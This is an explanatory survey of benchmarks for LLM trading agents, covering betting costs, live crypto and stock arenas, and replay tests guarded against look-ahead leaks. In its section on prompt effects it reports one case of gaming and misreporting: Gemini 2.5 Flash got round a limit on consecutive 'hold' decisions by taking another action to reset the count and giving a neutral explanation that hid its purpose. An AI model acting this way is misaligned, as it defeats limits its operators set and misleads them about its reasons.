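| Large-company shares | Very high | Few, except around earnings | None | Very deep | Under 0.1% each way |
| Crypto perpetual futures | Probably high | Few, as coins move together | None | Deep for major coins | About 0.05% each way, multiplied by borrowing |
| Prediction markets | Uneven, worst for unlikely events | Many, but contracts on one event are linked | A day to many months | Thin outside the largest events | About 2% to buy near 50 cents, plus any fees |
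| Sports betting | High for major football | Many | End of the match | Bookmakers may limit stakes | Overround, often about 5% |

### What an edge has to pay for

Bookmakers build their charge into the odds as an overround, the amount by which the probabilities implied by the odds add up to more than 100%. In UK football, the overround is typically below 10% for two-outcome bets, according to *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes* (2025). It is about 5.3% in the football test by Grady and colleagues.

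Suppose that a bookmaker considers two outcomes equally likely and adds this margin evenly. The odds then imply 52.65% for each outcome, and a winning $1 bet returns 1/0.5265, or about $1.90. A bettor who correctly estimates one outcome at 52% can expect

0.52 / 0.5265 − 1 = −1.2%

The bettor's estimate is two percentage points better than the bookmaker's, but each bet still loses 1.2% on average. At fair odds, the same estimate would earn 4%. To make money in this market, a model has to find outcomes whose probability is more than 2.65 percentage points above the bookmaker's estimate.

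Prediction markets can be just as expensive. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted another trader's offer a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. A buyer who accepted an offer at 51 cents paid a fee of 1.75 cents, and would lose 1.4% on average even after correctly estimating the chance at 52%.

Fees on perpetual futures look much lower as a share of the position, but they can be large as a share of the trader's deposit. Hyperliquid's basic fee for accepting an offer is 0.045% of the position, according to Eco's *Hyperliquid Fees Explained*, so opening and closing a $10,000 position costs $9. A trader may hold that position with a deposit of only $1,000. Ten such round trips a day would cost $90, or 9% of the deposit, so an agent trading this often needs a considerable edge to break even.

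### Large errors that earn little

The most consistent error in prediction markets is that people pay too much for unlikely outcomes. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. On average, buyers of contracts costing up to 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made a small profit. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports the same pattern on Polymarket. The size of the errors depends on the subject. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that Akey and colleagues found especially large errors in weather contracts.

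Traders who exploit these errors gain a much smaller percentage than the traders on the other side lose. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time. Its buyers lose 40% on average. Someone who bets against it pays 95 cents and wins 97% of the time, for an average gain of only 2.1% before costs. Dubach found that the typical gap between buying and selling prices on Polymarket is about 18% of the price for contracts under 10 cents, or almost a cent on a 5-cent contract. Crossing half of that gap uses up nearly a quarter of the 2-cent gain.

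The top 1% of Polymarket users take 76.5% of the gains, according to figures from Akey and colleagues in the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars*. An LLM looking for mispriced contracts has to compete with these traders.

A regular pricing error can also let a model profit without doing research. For example, a model that has read that long shots are overpriced could make a small profit by betting against all of them. To find out whether research adds anything, the test maker can run this rule as a baseline and see which models beat it.

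### Two tests against market prices

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) recorded 38,666 Polymarket contracts between 6 and 12 February 2026, along with related news and the offers available at the time. It tested seven models, which could buy an outcome or skip the contract. A model could buy only if it was at least 60% confident, and it spent up to $10 per purchase, in proportion to its stated confidence. The paper scored the models on only 5,097 of the contracts, all of which had both news and offers recorded and had settled by 21 February.

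Two models made a profit. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash earned 17.6% on the money it staked and Google's Gemini 3 Flash earned 6.2%, while the other five lost between 9% and 25%. Gemini was right in 75% of its bets and MiMo in only 62%, but a winning bet on an unlikely outcome pays far more than one on a favourite. Some winning long shots returned over 1,000%.

A few such wins can produce a profit by luck. Cheng and colleagues report each model's average return per trade divided by its volatility, which was only 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. Even if MiMo had bet on all 5,097 contracts and their outcomes were independent, its average return would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. The evidence is weaker than that because many contracts concerned the same event. The five losses don't show that the market was too hard for LLMs in general, since most of the models were fast and cheap,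 and none cost more than $11.50 to run on the whole set.

The 2026 football World Cup allowed a test with stronger models and more accurate prices. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok on all 104 matches. About a day before each match, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. The bets paid out at real bookmakers' odds with an average overround of 5%.

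None of the models forecast better than the odds. Ding and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. With the overround removed, the odds scored 0.469, the best model 0.471 and the worst 0.483. All four models favoured the same outcome in 92% of matches, and their estimates closely followed the odds.

Their profits were much further apart. Grok earned 10.3% on the money it staked, GPT-5.5 8.0% and Gemini 3.7%, while Claude lost 18.1%. But a bettor who put $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, or 10.0%, without any forecasting. Favourites won more often than the odds implied. Grok bet against them only five times, while Claude did so in 58% of its bets. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market lost money for every model, though their results show Grok earned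 33% on its five such bets.

Claude's approach might have won in a different tournament. With 104 equal bets that each have a 60% chance of winning, luck alone typically moves the return by about eight percentage points, and by more with long shots. Another weakness is that the prices were mostly one bookmaker's opening odds. If the odds had moved by the day before the match, a model could use the latest news to bet at a price that was no longer available.

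### When a paper profit meets the order book

On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy from one another, and the order book lists the prices and amounts on offer. Bürgi and colleagues give a May 2025 example of a contract on whether US inflation in April would exceed 0.3%. Traders could buy $33.60 worth at 32 cents and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents.

Suppose a model correctly puts the chance at 34% and places a $1,000 order. A simple paper test would fill the whole order at 32 cents, for an expected profit of $62. In the actual order book, nearly all of it would fill at 33 cents, cutting the expected profit to $31. Kalshi's fee at the time would have been $47, turning this into an expected loss of $16 even though the forecast was better than the price.

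Cheng and colleagues accounted for this by making each simulated purchase use up the cheapest offers first. When they raised the basic bet from $10 towards $1,000, the returns of both profitable models shrank sharply, though MiMo's held up until about $500. They also converted MiMo's 17.6% return into a yearly rate of 4,067%, which assumes that equally good bets would be available all year. Bets of $1,000 already erode the profit in this market, so that rate is a poor guide to how much money anyone could make.

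A trader can also post an offer at a better price and wait. On Kalshi, traders who posted offers lost 9.6% per contract on average, compared with 31.5% for those who accepted them. But a posted offer may never be accepted, and acceptance often means the price has become a bad one for the trader who posted it. If someone offers to buy at 30 cents and new information raises the true chance to 40%, nobody will sell to them, but if it lowers the chance to 20%, many people will. A paper test that fills every posted offer therefore includes good trades that would never have happened. In *Prediction Arena*, live orders often failed because nobody would trade at the model's price, whereas simulated orders always succeeded.

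*ALPHAOPSBENCH* (2026) shows how much such assumptions can matter. It used one model, Qwen3.8-27B, to turn written trading ideas, such as following well-informed traders, into programs, and tested them on Polymarket records from June to September 2026, covering 1.28 million contracts. In a simulation that reconstructed the order book, only about 26% of orders went through, and the programs lost about 3.5% of their starting money on average. In another, which relied on past trades and assumed that more was available to buy, 96–98% of orders went through and the programs gained between 0.6% and 0.8%. The simulations used different sets of programs and different lengths of time, so unfilled orders may explain only part of the gap. A gain of less than 1% is not convincing if it depends on almost every order going through.

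Fees could also eliminate that gain. In a separate analysis of the trade-based simulation, the average return was 0.63% without fees, 0.22% with a 1% fee and −0.20% with a 2% fee. Fees made little difference in the order-book simulation, where the programs lost 6.9% without fees and 7.3% with a 3% fee. The 6.9% loss came from the programs' choices and the prices they paid.

Thin markets can limit losses too. For one contract, the program bought the same 43.5 shares for $32.31 whether its order was small or 16 times larger, because no more shares were available at an acceptable price. The shares became worthless, so a simulation that filled the larger order completely would have greatly overstated the program's loss.

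A test maker can limit bets to the amounts on offer, or use only heavily traded events. The second option still leaves thousands of events. According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the top 1% of Polymarket events account for 64% of trading, and in a dataset of 764,000 events that is about 7,600. Heavily traded events can still be mispriced. On Kalshi, long shots were overpriced even in the most traded fifth of contracts, by about as much as in most of the others, although the error was weaker in 2025 than in the year before.

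## Running models live with real or simulated money

A live arena runs a model in a loop. The harness, the software around the model, puts current prices and the account's state into a prompt. The model replies with a decision to buy, sell or wait, and the harness turns any decision to trade into an order. With real money, the order goes to an exchange and fills only if another trader accepts it. With simulated money, the harness calculates a fill from live prices. In both cases, the harness then records the prompt, reply and any order or fill, updates the account, and starts again.

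A model that trades live can't have seen the outcome of a trade in its training data, because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the model decides. A newer model that someone later runs on the recorded prices may have seen it.

Nof1, the company behind the 2025 contest Alpha Arena, published one trade in full. At 10:10 New York time on 19 October, the harness sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators (formulas that summarise past price movements) for six cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin was at $107,982.50, and Claude's account was worth $10,258.87. Claude decided to buy 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, with 20 times leverage, so the position was 20 times the deposit behind it. Claude also had to give a short justification, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and an exit plan. Its confidence was 0.72, and it planned to sell at $111,000 for a profit or at $106,361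 for a loss.

The order filled at $108,026. The harness prompted Claude every two to three minutes, and Claude kept to its plan through 443 consecutive prompts over almost 16 hours, until bitcoin reached $111,000 and the position closed automatically. The 2.8% rise earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of Claude's starting money. A 1.5% fall would have automatically closed the position at a loss of about $1,030.

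### Alpha Arena's first season

Season 1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 in real money to trade perpetual futures for six cryptocurrencies on the Hyperliquid exchange. They all received the same instructions and numerical data, without news or web search. They had access to their open positions and exit plans but not their earlier reasoning, and they couldn't add to an open position. Nof1 chose crypto because the market never closes and outsiders can check every trade on Hyperliquid.

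Published accounts of the final balances disagree. The founder's figures below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other column is calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

| Model | Founder's figures | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
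| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

The two sets agree on the winners but differ by more than $1,000 for Claude, Grok and Gemini, and they rank Grok and Gemini in opposite order. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an overview on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), gives percentages that match the second set. The sets may differ because one was calculated at a different moment, while positions were still open. In both sets, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money.

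The models also differed in how often they traded and how large their positions were. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, while Qwen made 43 and paid $1,654. At Hyperliquid's basic fee of 0.045% each way, that implies an average position of roughly $43,000 for Qwen and $6,000 for Gemini, so the number of trades alone would be a misleading measure of caution. All six models made money on only 25–30% of their trades, so their results depended on a few large gains.

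### How much depended on the prompt

Before the season, Nof1 found that small changes to the prompt changed the models' behavior. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained it, so they mistook falling prices for rising ones or the reverse. Nof1 fixed this by reversing the list. Another version of the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and some models became indecisive until Nof1 defined the terms clearly.

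One trial limited the model to three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a complaint about the limit in its private reasoning. It then used a different permitted action to reset the count, gave a neutral explanation for that action, and resumed holding. Models also had trouble with their own plans. GPT-5 wrote an exit condition and later expressed uncertainty about what its own phrase meant.

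Other prompt changes affected trading style more directly. In early trials, the models took many tiny profits that were consumed by fees. Nof1 therefore told them to make fewer, larger trades, introduced leverage, and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. Qwen routinely stated the highest confidence and took the largest positions, while GPT-5 stated the lowest confidence. Nof1 found no connection between confidence and results. Qwen may therefore have won partly because the instruction led a confident model to make bigger bets during a period when some of those bets paid off.

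Nof1 reports these problems as examples and doesn't measure how much each one changed a model's profit. It says the rankings changed from one trial run to another. It also cautions that a single run can't establish a best trading model, and that this season suffered from prompt bias, small samples and a short test period. Nof1 puts more trust in habits that recurred across several trials, such as Claude's reluctance to bet on falling prices.

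### Ross's random traders

By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. Magnus Ross, the blogger behind *Zero alpha*, compared the models with simulated random traders around that time. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the leading model.

Ross noted that 10% doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The 10% figure also understates the role luck could have played, because the leader was the best of six models. If six traders acted randomly and independently, at least one would do that well 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The models weren't independent, since the coins tend to rise and fall together, so the right figure is between 10% and 47%.

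The market then turned, and the final results looked no better than random. The models may still have had some skill, because random trading with high leverage produces such a wide range of results that a modest edge would be invisible after two and a half weeks. Ross also doubts that the models' trading habits reflect anything deep, and suggests that they might come from each model's bias towards certain words. Nof1's trials don't settle this, because such a bias would also recur from run to run.

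### Season 1.5 and the wait for season 2

In season 1.5, which began on 20 November 2025 and lasted two weeks, Nof1 moved to tokens that track the Nasdaq 100 index and US technology shares such as Nvidia and Tesla. The tokens trade on a crypto platform, so they can be harder to buy and sell than the shares. Nof1 ran four contests at the same time and gave each of the eight models $10,000 per contest, or $320,000 in total. One contest served as a baseline, one required defensive trading with strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' balances, and one allowed maximum leverage.

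The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money and only six made a profit, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.6% in the contest where models could see their rivals' balances. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt, up from 43 in all of season 1.

Grok gained 12.1% across all four contests, according to 新浪网, so about 70% of its profit came from a single account. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* puts the combined gain at about 10.6% and reports that Grok was the only model to make money. That is compatible with six profitable accounts if the other models gained less in one contest than they lost in the rest.

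Running several prompts improved on season 1 because it gave some idea of how much a result depends on the instructions. But each model had only one account per prompt, so when Grok did better in one contest than in another, the difference could have come from the prompt or from luck. A second account with the same prompt would have helped to tell which.

No further season had begun by late November 2026. Nof1 raised $15 million in May, and one of the lead investors, SUI Group, announced that season 2 would feature Nof1's own models, with web search and more time to reason, and that a consumer trading platform would follow. SUI Group also wrote that the first results had validated Nof1's thesis that leading models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade well, but the results can't have shown this because no model with such training took part. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, similarly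 told Bloomberg that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" without sophisticated software and data around them. That may be true, but his company plans to sell such software. If season 2 goes ahead as announced, Nof1 will also judge a contest in which its own models compete.

Other arenas have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. With several models in an arena, one could easily make money by chance. Public arenas may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that anyone whose LLM trading agent starts to work will keep quiet about it, because they can make more by trading with it than by publicizing it.

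### The same models in three markets

Researchers have also built live tests, including LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena. The closest in time to Alpha Arena, *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gave six models the same tools and let them find their own information. The models could look up prices, search the web, fetch financial news, do calculations and place trades. From 1 October to 7 November 2025, each model made hourly trades in Nasdaq 100 shares and daily trades in shares from the SSE 50, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai. Each also traded ten cryptocurrencies daily from 1 to 14 November.

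| Agent | US shares | Shanghai shares | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.56% | +1.31% | −14.80% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | +8.39% | −1.23% | −12.18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.11% | +0.84% | −15.30% |
| GPT-5 | +1.56% | −3.53% | −16.41% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.39% | −3.86% | −16.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06% | −1.53% | −18.63% |
| Market index or index fund | +1.87% | +1.65% | −14.30% |

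Three models beat the index fund in the US, one beat the index in crypto, and none did in Shanghai. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents outperform more easily in very liquid markets, and that success in one market doesn't carry over well to others. The first conclusion is shaky because the agents traded hourly in the US but daily in Shanghai. The difference in results could come from the trading interval, or from market conditions that happened to suit the agents in those five weeks.

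The results don't fit the second conclusion well. MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude took the top three places in all three markets. If rankings were random, the same three models would do this only once in 400 tests. That figure overstates the evidence, because such patterns are easy to find afterwards and the test periods overlap, but the result still suggests some lasting difference between the agents. The difference may not be in forecasting. DeepSeek lost the least in crypto largely because it held up to 41% of its money in cash while prices fell.

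Alpha Arena ran during the same autumn. DeepSeek did well in both tests and GPT-5 did badly in both. But Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena's first season and came fifth or sixth of six in every market here. The two tests used different prompts, tools, leverage and assets, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap in Qwen's results.

Fan and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning, which makes single decisions easier to judge. On 10 October, DeepSeek found news that President Trump was threatening large new tariffs on Chinese goods. It cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, bought shares in food and electricity companies, and held more cash, on a day when the Nasdaq fell more than 3%. Later that month it relied on a single news report about the Chinese market, moved into banks and traditional energy, and missed a strong rise in Shanghai. A reader could not tell from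 the profit figures alone that DeepSeek had checked its information in the first case but not in the second.

The search tool in *AI-Trader* returns only items published up to the "current simulated time". This restriction is harmless during a live run. Running the same software on past dates is a replay, however, and its fairness depends on how well the filter works and what the model already knows about that period.

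### Two fleets of agents with the same model

Contests between models provide little evidence about the effect of the rest of the harness. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (September 2026) provides better evidence because nearly all its agents ran on similar models but had different settings. The DX Research Group operated both fleets described in the paper.

In the first, 3,505 agents traded memecoins with their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Every agent used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and made a decision about every five minutes. The median agent finished with 49% of its starting money, and 16% made a profit. A fee of 2.3% per trade made this a particularly expensive market. Users still withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so the large accounts probably lost a much smaller share than the typical account. The agents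 also crowded into the same trades, with 1,544 of them buying the same coin within an hour on 1 March.

The second fleet, on Hyperliquid, ran from June to August 2026, and most accounts started with $10,000 in simulated money. Users set five sliders from 1 to 5, covering settings such as risk and trading frequency, and could add written instructions. These choices largely determined how the agents behaved. Leverage rose by about 0.4 times the deposit with each step up on the risk slider, and when users named a leverage figure in their instructions, the agents followed it closely. But the agents hardly reacted to the market. Their median leverage was five times the deposit in both the calmest and the most volatile conditions, even though the exchange's rules forced positions to close six times as often in the most volatile conditions.

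The way the prompt displayed assets also affected what agents traded. It listed the three biggest gainers, along with the biggest losers and the most traded assets. Agents opened positions in the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as in the fourth, which was in a similar condition but not on the list. This is the only clearly causal result in the record, and it means a test maker can change which assets a model appears to prefer by lengthening a list.

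Extra instructions didn't fix the agents' poor risk control. The researchers asked agents to state how far the price could move before a position was forcibly closed. Agents that did so chose the same position sizes as before, and 5.8% of their positions ended in forced closure, compared with 1.2% for agents that didn't. Automatic exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain worked better, improving the result by an average of 0.39% per position, but none of the exit rules tested made the agents profitable.

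The models in the record hardly varied, so it can't show that settings generally matter more than the choice of model. The researchers did compare three leading models on 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in decision quality. The cheapest cost $8.25 to run, and Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61. The situations were mostly short-term crypto trades, where a better model may have little useful information to draw on.

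The researchers retracted three of their earlier results. The first was an edge from prices that seemed to lag on some of Hyperliquid's newer markets, but it came from a timestamp error. The other two each identified a group of agents as the only profitable one. The researchers withdrew both claims after finding that the groups had traded on different days from the other agents.

Further checks showed that such mistakes arise easily. Groups of agents with identical prompts ended up about $3,500 apart. The researchers also ran pairs of identical set-ups on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one set-up lost $88 and the other gained $21. In another, one gained $9 and the other lost $75. Researchers can't detect such differences in an arena with only one account per model.

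### Money, interval, leverage and length

Nof1 chose real money because simulated trading hides problems with filling orders. These problems are serious in thin markets such as Polymarket but matter less for a $67,000 bitcoin position on a busy exchange. Season 1.5 lost roughly $107,000 of real money, with only one account for each pairing of model and prompt. With simulated money, the same test could run 20 copies of each model for only the cost of computing.

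The simulation must charge for everything the exchange would charge for. The second fleet's software assumed that every order filled at the current price, ignored funding payments, and kept losing positions open about twice as long as Hyperliquid would have. Funding can become significant when a leveraged position is held for weeks. At the funding rates in Claude's prompts, its bitcoin trade cost about $10 in funding over 16 hours, compared with about $60 in trading fees at the basic rate. The higher of those funding rates, paid for 17 days, comes to 0.5% of the position, or 10% of the deposit at 20 times leverage. A sensible compromise is to run most accounts on simulated money and a few small ones on real money, and to compare their fills.

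A shorter trading interval produces more decisions but not much more evidence. Prompting a model every 2.5 minutes for 17 days takes about 9,800 calls, yet Claude's 443 decisions to hold produced a single result. Frequent prompts also give models more chances to run up fees. In the second fleet, positions held for less than an hour lost money on average while those held for a day or more gained, though this may be partly because losing positions closed early. Hourly or daily decisions leave time to read and reason, and they are better for testing an LLM. Because a 15-minute shift can turn a gain into a loss, the copies of each model should trade at staggered times.

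Leverage makes results larger and noisier without improving anyone's forecasts. It also lowers the typical result. Suppose a trader with no edge keeps positions worth L times the account, in assets with a daily volatility of σ. The average profit is zero before costs, but the median account grows each day by about

growth = −L²σ² / 2

During the bitcoin trade, Claude held positions worth about $91,000 in an account of $12,300, all bets on rising prices, so L was 7.4. If volatility is 2% a day, the formula gives a loss of 1.1% a day, or 17% over a season of 17 days. Without leverage, the loss would be 0.3% over the same period. Some of the losses that four of the six models made in season 1 may therefore have come from leverage rather than bad forecasts. A test of forecasting should forbid leverage or fix position sizes by a formula. If the test is meant to measure risk control, the model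 has to choose its own leverage, and the harness's instructions should not encourage large bets.

Most arenas have run for two to five weeks, which usually covers only one kind of market conditions and is too short to separate skill from luck. If Alpha Arena's first season had ended on 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek would have finished with gains of more than 100%, but a week later their gains were 22% and 5%. Organisers should therefore fix the end date in advance and publish each account's value throughout the run. A run of several months would cover more varied conditions, but the tested models may have successors by the time it ends, and models released later can't be tested live on the same days.

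## Replaying past markets without showing the model the future

A replay can test a model released next year on the same trading days as today's models. Test makers can also repeat each run with several seeds, choose periods in which prices rose, fell or crashed, and get results quickly. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models trade Chinese shares through 27 months of past prices three times, which took at most three days per model.

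*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduces rta-bench-1, a replay of the US stock market. It covers 2020, when a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost a third of its value and then recovered to finish up 17.2%; 2022, when the fund lost 18.6%; and January to November 2026, when it gained 12.1%. In each run, the model starts with $100,000, can invest in 56 large companies, and chooses its trades after the close of every fifth trading day. Six models completed 91 runs, none with a significant alpha.

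A replay also lets a test maker rerun the same months with one thing changed. When Wang removed the headlines from 18 runs, returns changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7. The agents had often cited news as the reason for a trade, but there was no sign that the headlines raised their returns.

A replay of past markets is useless as a benchmark if the model has information about what happens next. This look-ahead can enter through the dates on the news, the list of assets, or the model's training.

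### A headline published at 16:05

The New York stock market closes at 16:00. Suppose a company's shares close at $100, the company reports unexpectedly high profits at 16:05, and the shares open at $104 the next morning. Many replays match headlines to prices by date alone, so they pair this headline with the $100 closing price. A trading program then buys at $100 using news that came out after the market closed. A real trader who waited for the next opening would have paid $104, so the replay shows a gain of $4 per share that this trader would not have made.

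Wang measured this effect with a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut. On the 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades ran from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline appeared at its publication time and trades began at the next opening.

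The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines gained an average of 103 basis points in the flawed version and lost an average of 8.3 in the corrected one. If each headline led to one of the flawed version's 444 trades, the other 266 trades lost about 16 basis points on average, so the whole profit came from news that the rule used too early.

LLM agents gained nothing measurable from the same mistake. Wang showed two models each evening's headlines before they decided, but still filled their orders at the next opening, when prices had already reacted. Their returns fell by 1.4 points on average, well within the range of chance. Filling orders at the next opening is therefore an easy but partial protection against one of the worst effects of misdated news. The early headlines still changed how the agents traded, and their worst five-day loss grew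 by 1.1 points.

When a headline's timestamp is unclear, rta-bench-1 shows it late rather than early. A headline with a date but no time counts only from the end of that day. This delay matters because news loses value quickly. For ten heavily covered companies in 2026, earnings and outlook news moved the shares by 0.40% relative to the index within about an hour. Wang concludes that what remained after that was too small to measure, though the estimate was 0.41% after costs, about as large as the first move, and so uncertain that the true value could be zero. A replay that makes agents wait until morning may therefore remove the real advantage of reacting quickly, as well as the false advantage of seeing news before it was published.

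Some inputs other than news also have misleading dates. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, points out that companies revise their accounts and news agencies correct their stories, so a database may contain a revised version under the original date. An agent's own notes can also reveal later events if the agent wrote them after a trade and the harness supplies them when replaying an earlier day.

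### Testing the replay with a random future

Even with correct dates, a bug in the harness can show the model later information. Wang checks for this by taking a recorded run, replacing every price and headline after a chosen cut day with random data, and rerunning the software with the model's recorded replies. The prompts up to the cut day must match the originals character for character. Any difference means that later data has reached a prompt. The check needs no new calls to the model, so it costs almost nothing.

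To test the check, Wang planted four bugs in each of 12 recorded runs, making 48 leaks. One bug matched headlines by date, one put the next day's return in the prompt, one read headline times four hours early, and one dated every twentieth headline three days early.

The check initially missed 12 of the 48 leaks. It used cut days at fixed points in each period, but the agents made decisions only every fifth day, and none of the 2026 cuts fell on a decision day. A one-day leak therefore changed nothing that the check compared. After Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks with no false alarms.

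This method relies on the timestamps in the data. If a news supplier dates a headline too early, the software will treat it as already published and leave it in. The method also can't detect what the model learned in training, as Xu and colleagues note about this kind of test.

### Lists made of survivors

The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are among the largest in the US today. A portfolio with equal amounts of money in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the index fund. Equal weighting may account for some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from choosing the companies with hindsight, since nobody in January 2020 knew which ones would still be among the largest in 2026. An agent choosing at random from this list would have had a good chance of beating the market. Wang keeps the list but reports the equal-weight portfolio next to the agents' results, as a fairer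 baseline than the index.

Many earlier studies used a handful of famous shares such as Tesla and Amazon, which are famous partly because they rose so much. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents FinSABER, a framework that removes this bias by choosing shares from the S&P 500's membership as it stood at each point in the past, including companies that later left the stock exchange. FinSABER also tests over two decades instead of a few months.

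Li and colleagues retested the LLM agents FinMem and FinAgent, which their developers had each tested on five or six assets for six months. They began with the original period, October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla. In the reruns, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o, still much better than holding the shares, which fell by 20.5%. On Microsoft, it lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o, while the shares rose by 21.2%.

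Most of the remaining advantage disappeared in the longer and wider tests. When FinSABER picked five companies at random for each period, buying and holding them earned an average of 6.7% a year, FinAgent earned 4.5%, and FinMem lost 0.1%. FinAgent earned more than buy-and-hold among shares that had recently risen (14.0% a year against 9.9%), but its Sharpe ratio was much lower (0.10 against 0.38).

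FinSABER controls the data that agents receive but not what the underlying models learned in training, which probably included information about much of the test period. That information should have helped the agents, so their failure to beat buy-and-hold is more convincing than a success in the same test would have been.

### What the model remembers

Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna's memory directly by asking it how individual shares had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual movements was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff (the date its training data ends), the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance. On the 2022 periods, Claude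 Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.52, but the small model Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.06.

A model may remember a period without using that memory to trade. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when it was given company names than when it was given the same data without them. Wang also compared 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model was given real names and dates. The runs with real names and dates earned 1.3 points more on average, but they also followed the market more closely, and their stock picking was no better. This is reassuring about one task, but other models or questions might draw more on memory.

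Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing the limits of telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events. More serious remedies change the test period, the data or the model.

### Trading only after the cutoff

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3 March to 30 June 2025, after the training cutoffs of the leading models at the time, to keep models from relying on remembered outcomes. Each model started with $100,000 and could trade 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index. Every morning it received opening prices, its current holdings and up to five recent news articles per company. It then chose companies to examine more closely, received figures such as their price-to-earnings ratios, and decided what to buy or sell.

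The 13 models' average returns over three runs ranged from −2.8% to 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for holding equal amounts of all 20 shares. In the results table, eight models earned more than this baseline, although the paper's summary states that most struggled to beat it. Eleven ranked above it on a combined score that also rewards smaller losses along the way.

Neither count is strong evidence, because the simulation charges no trading costs and most of the gaps are about two points or less. In a separate trial with the same number of shares, GPT-OSS-120B's returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs.

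The rankings also depended on whether the market was rising or falling. GPT-OSS-120B came last when prices fell between January and April 2025 and first when they rose between May and August. All the models did worse than the baseline in the falling market and better in the rising one. The agents in rta-bench-1 did the opposite, trailing the index in 2026 and losing less than it did in 2022. Li and colleagues found that LLM agents were too cautious when prices rose and too aggressive when they fell. Results from four clean months are therefore a poor guide to how a model would do in other conditions.

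Newer models may also have trained on a test period that earlier models had not seen. Four of the six models in rta-bench-1 have training cutoffs after StockBench's last day, so they may have read about the whole test. Chen and colleagues plan to keep replacing the data with newer months. This keeps the test unseen for new models, but their scores will no longer be comparable with those of models tested earlier. Training cutoffs are also reported by the companies that train the models, and outsiders usually can't verify them.

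### Hiding names and dates

Masking makes older periods usable by hiding details that would let the model identify the company and year. Zhu and colleagues gave a model only a share's prices, trading volumes and real stock code, and it called the share a "defensive blue-chip", which it must have known from its training. When they hid the code and supplied the same numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials.

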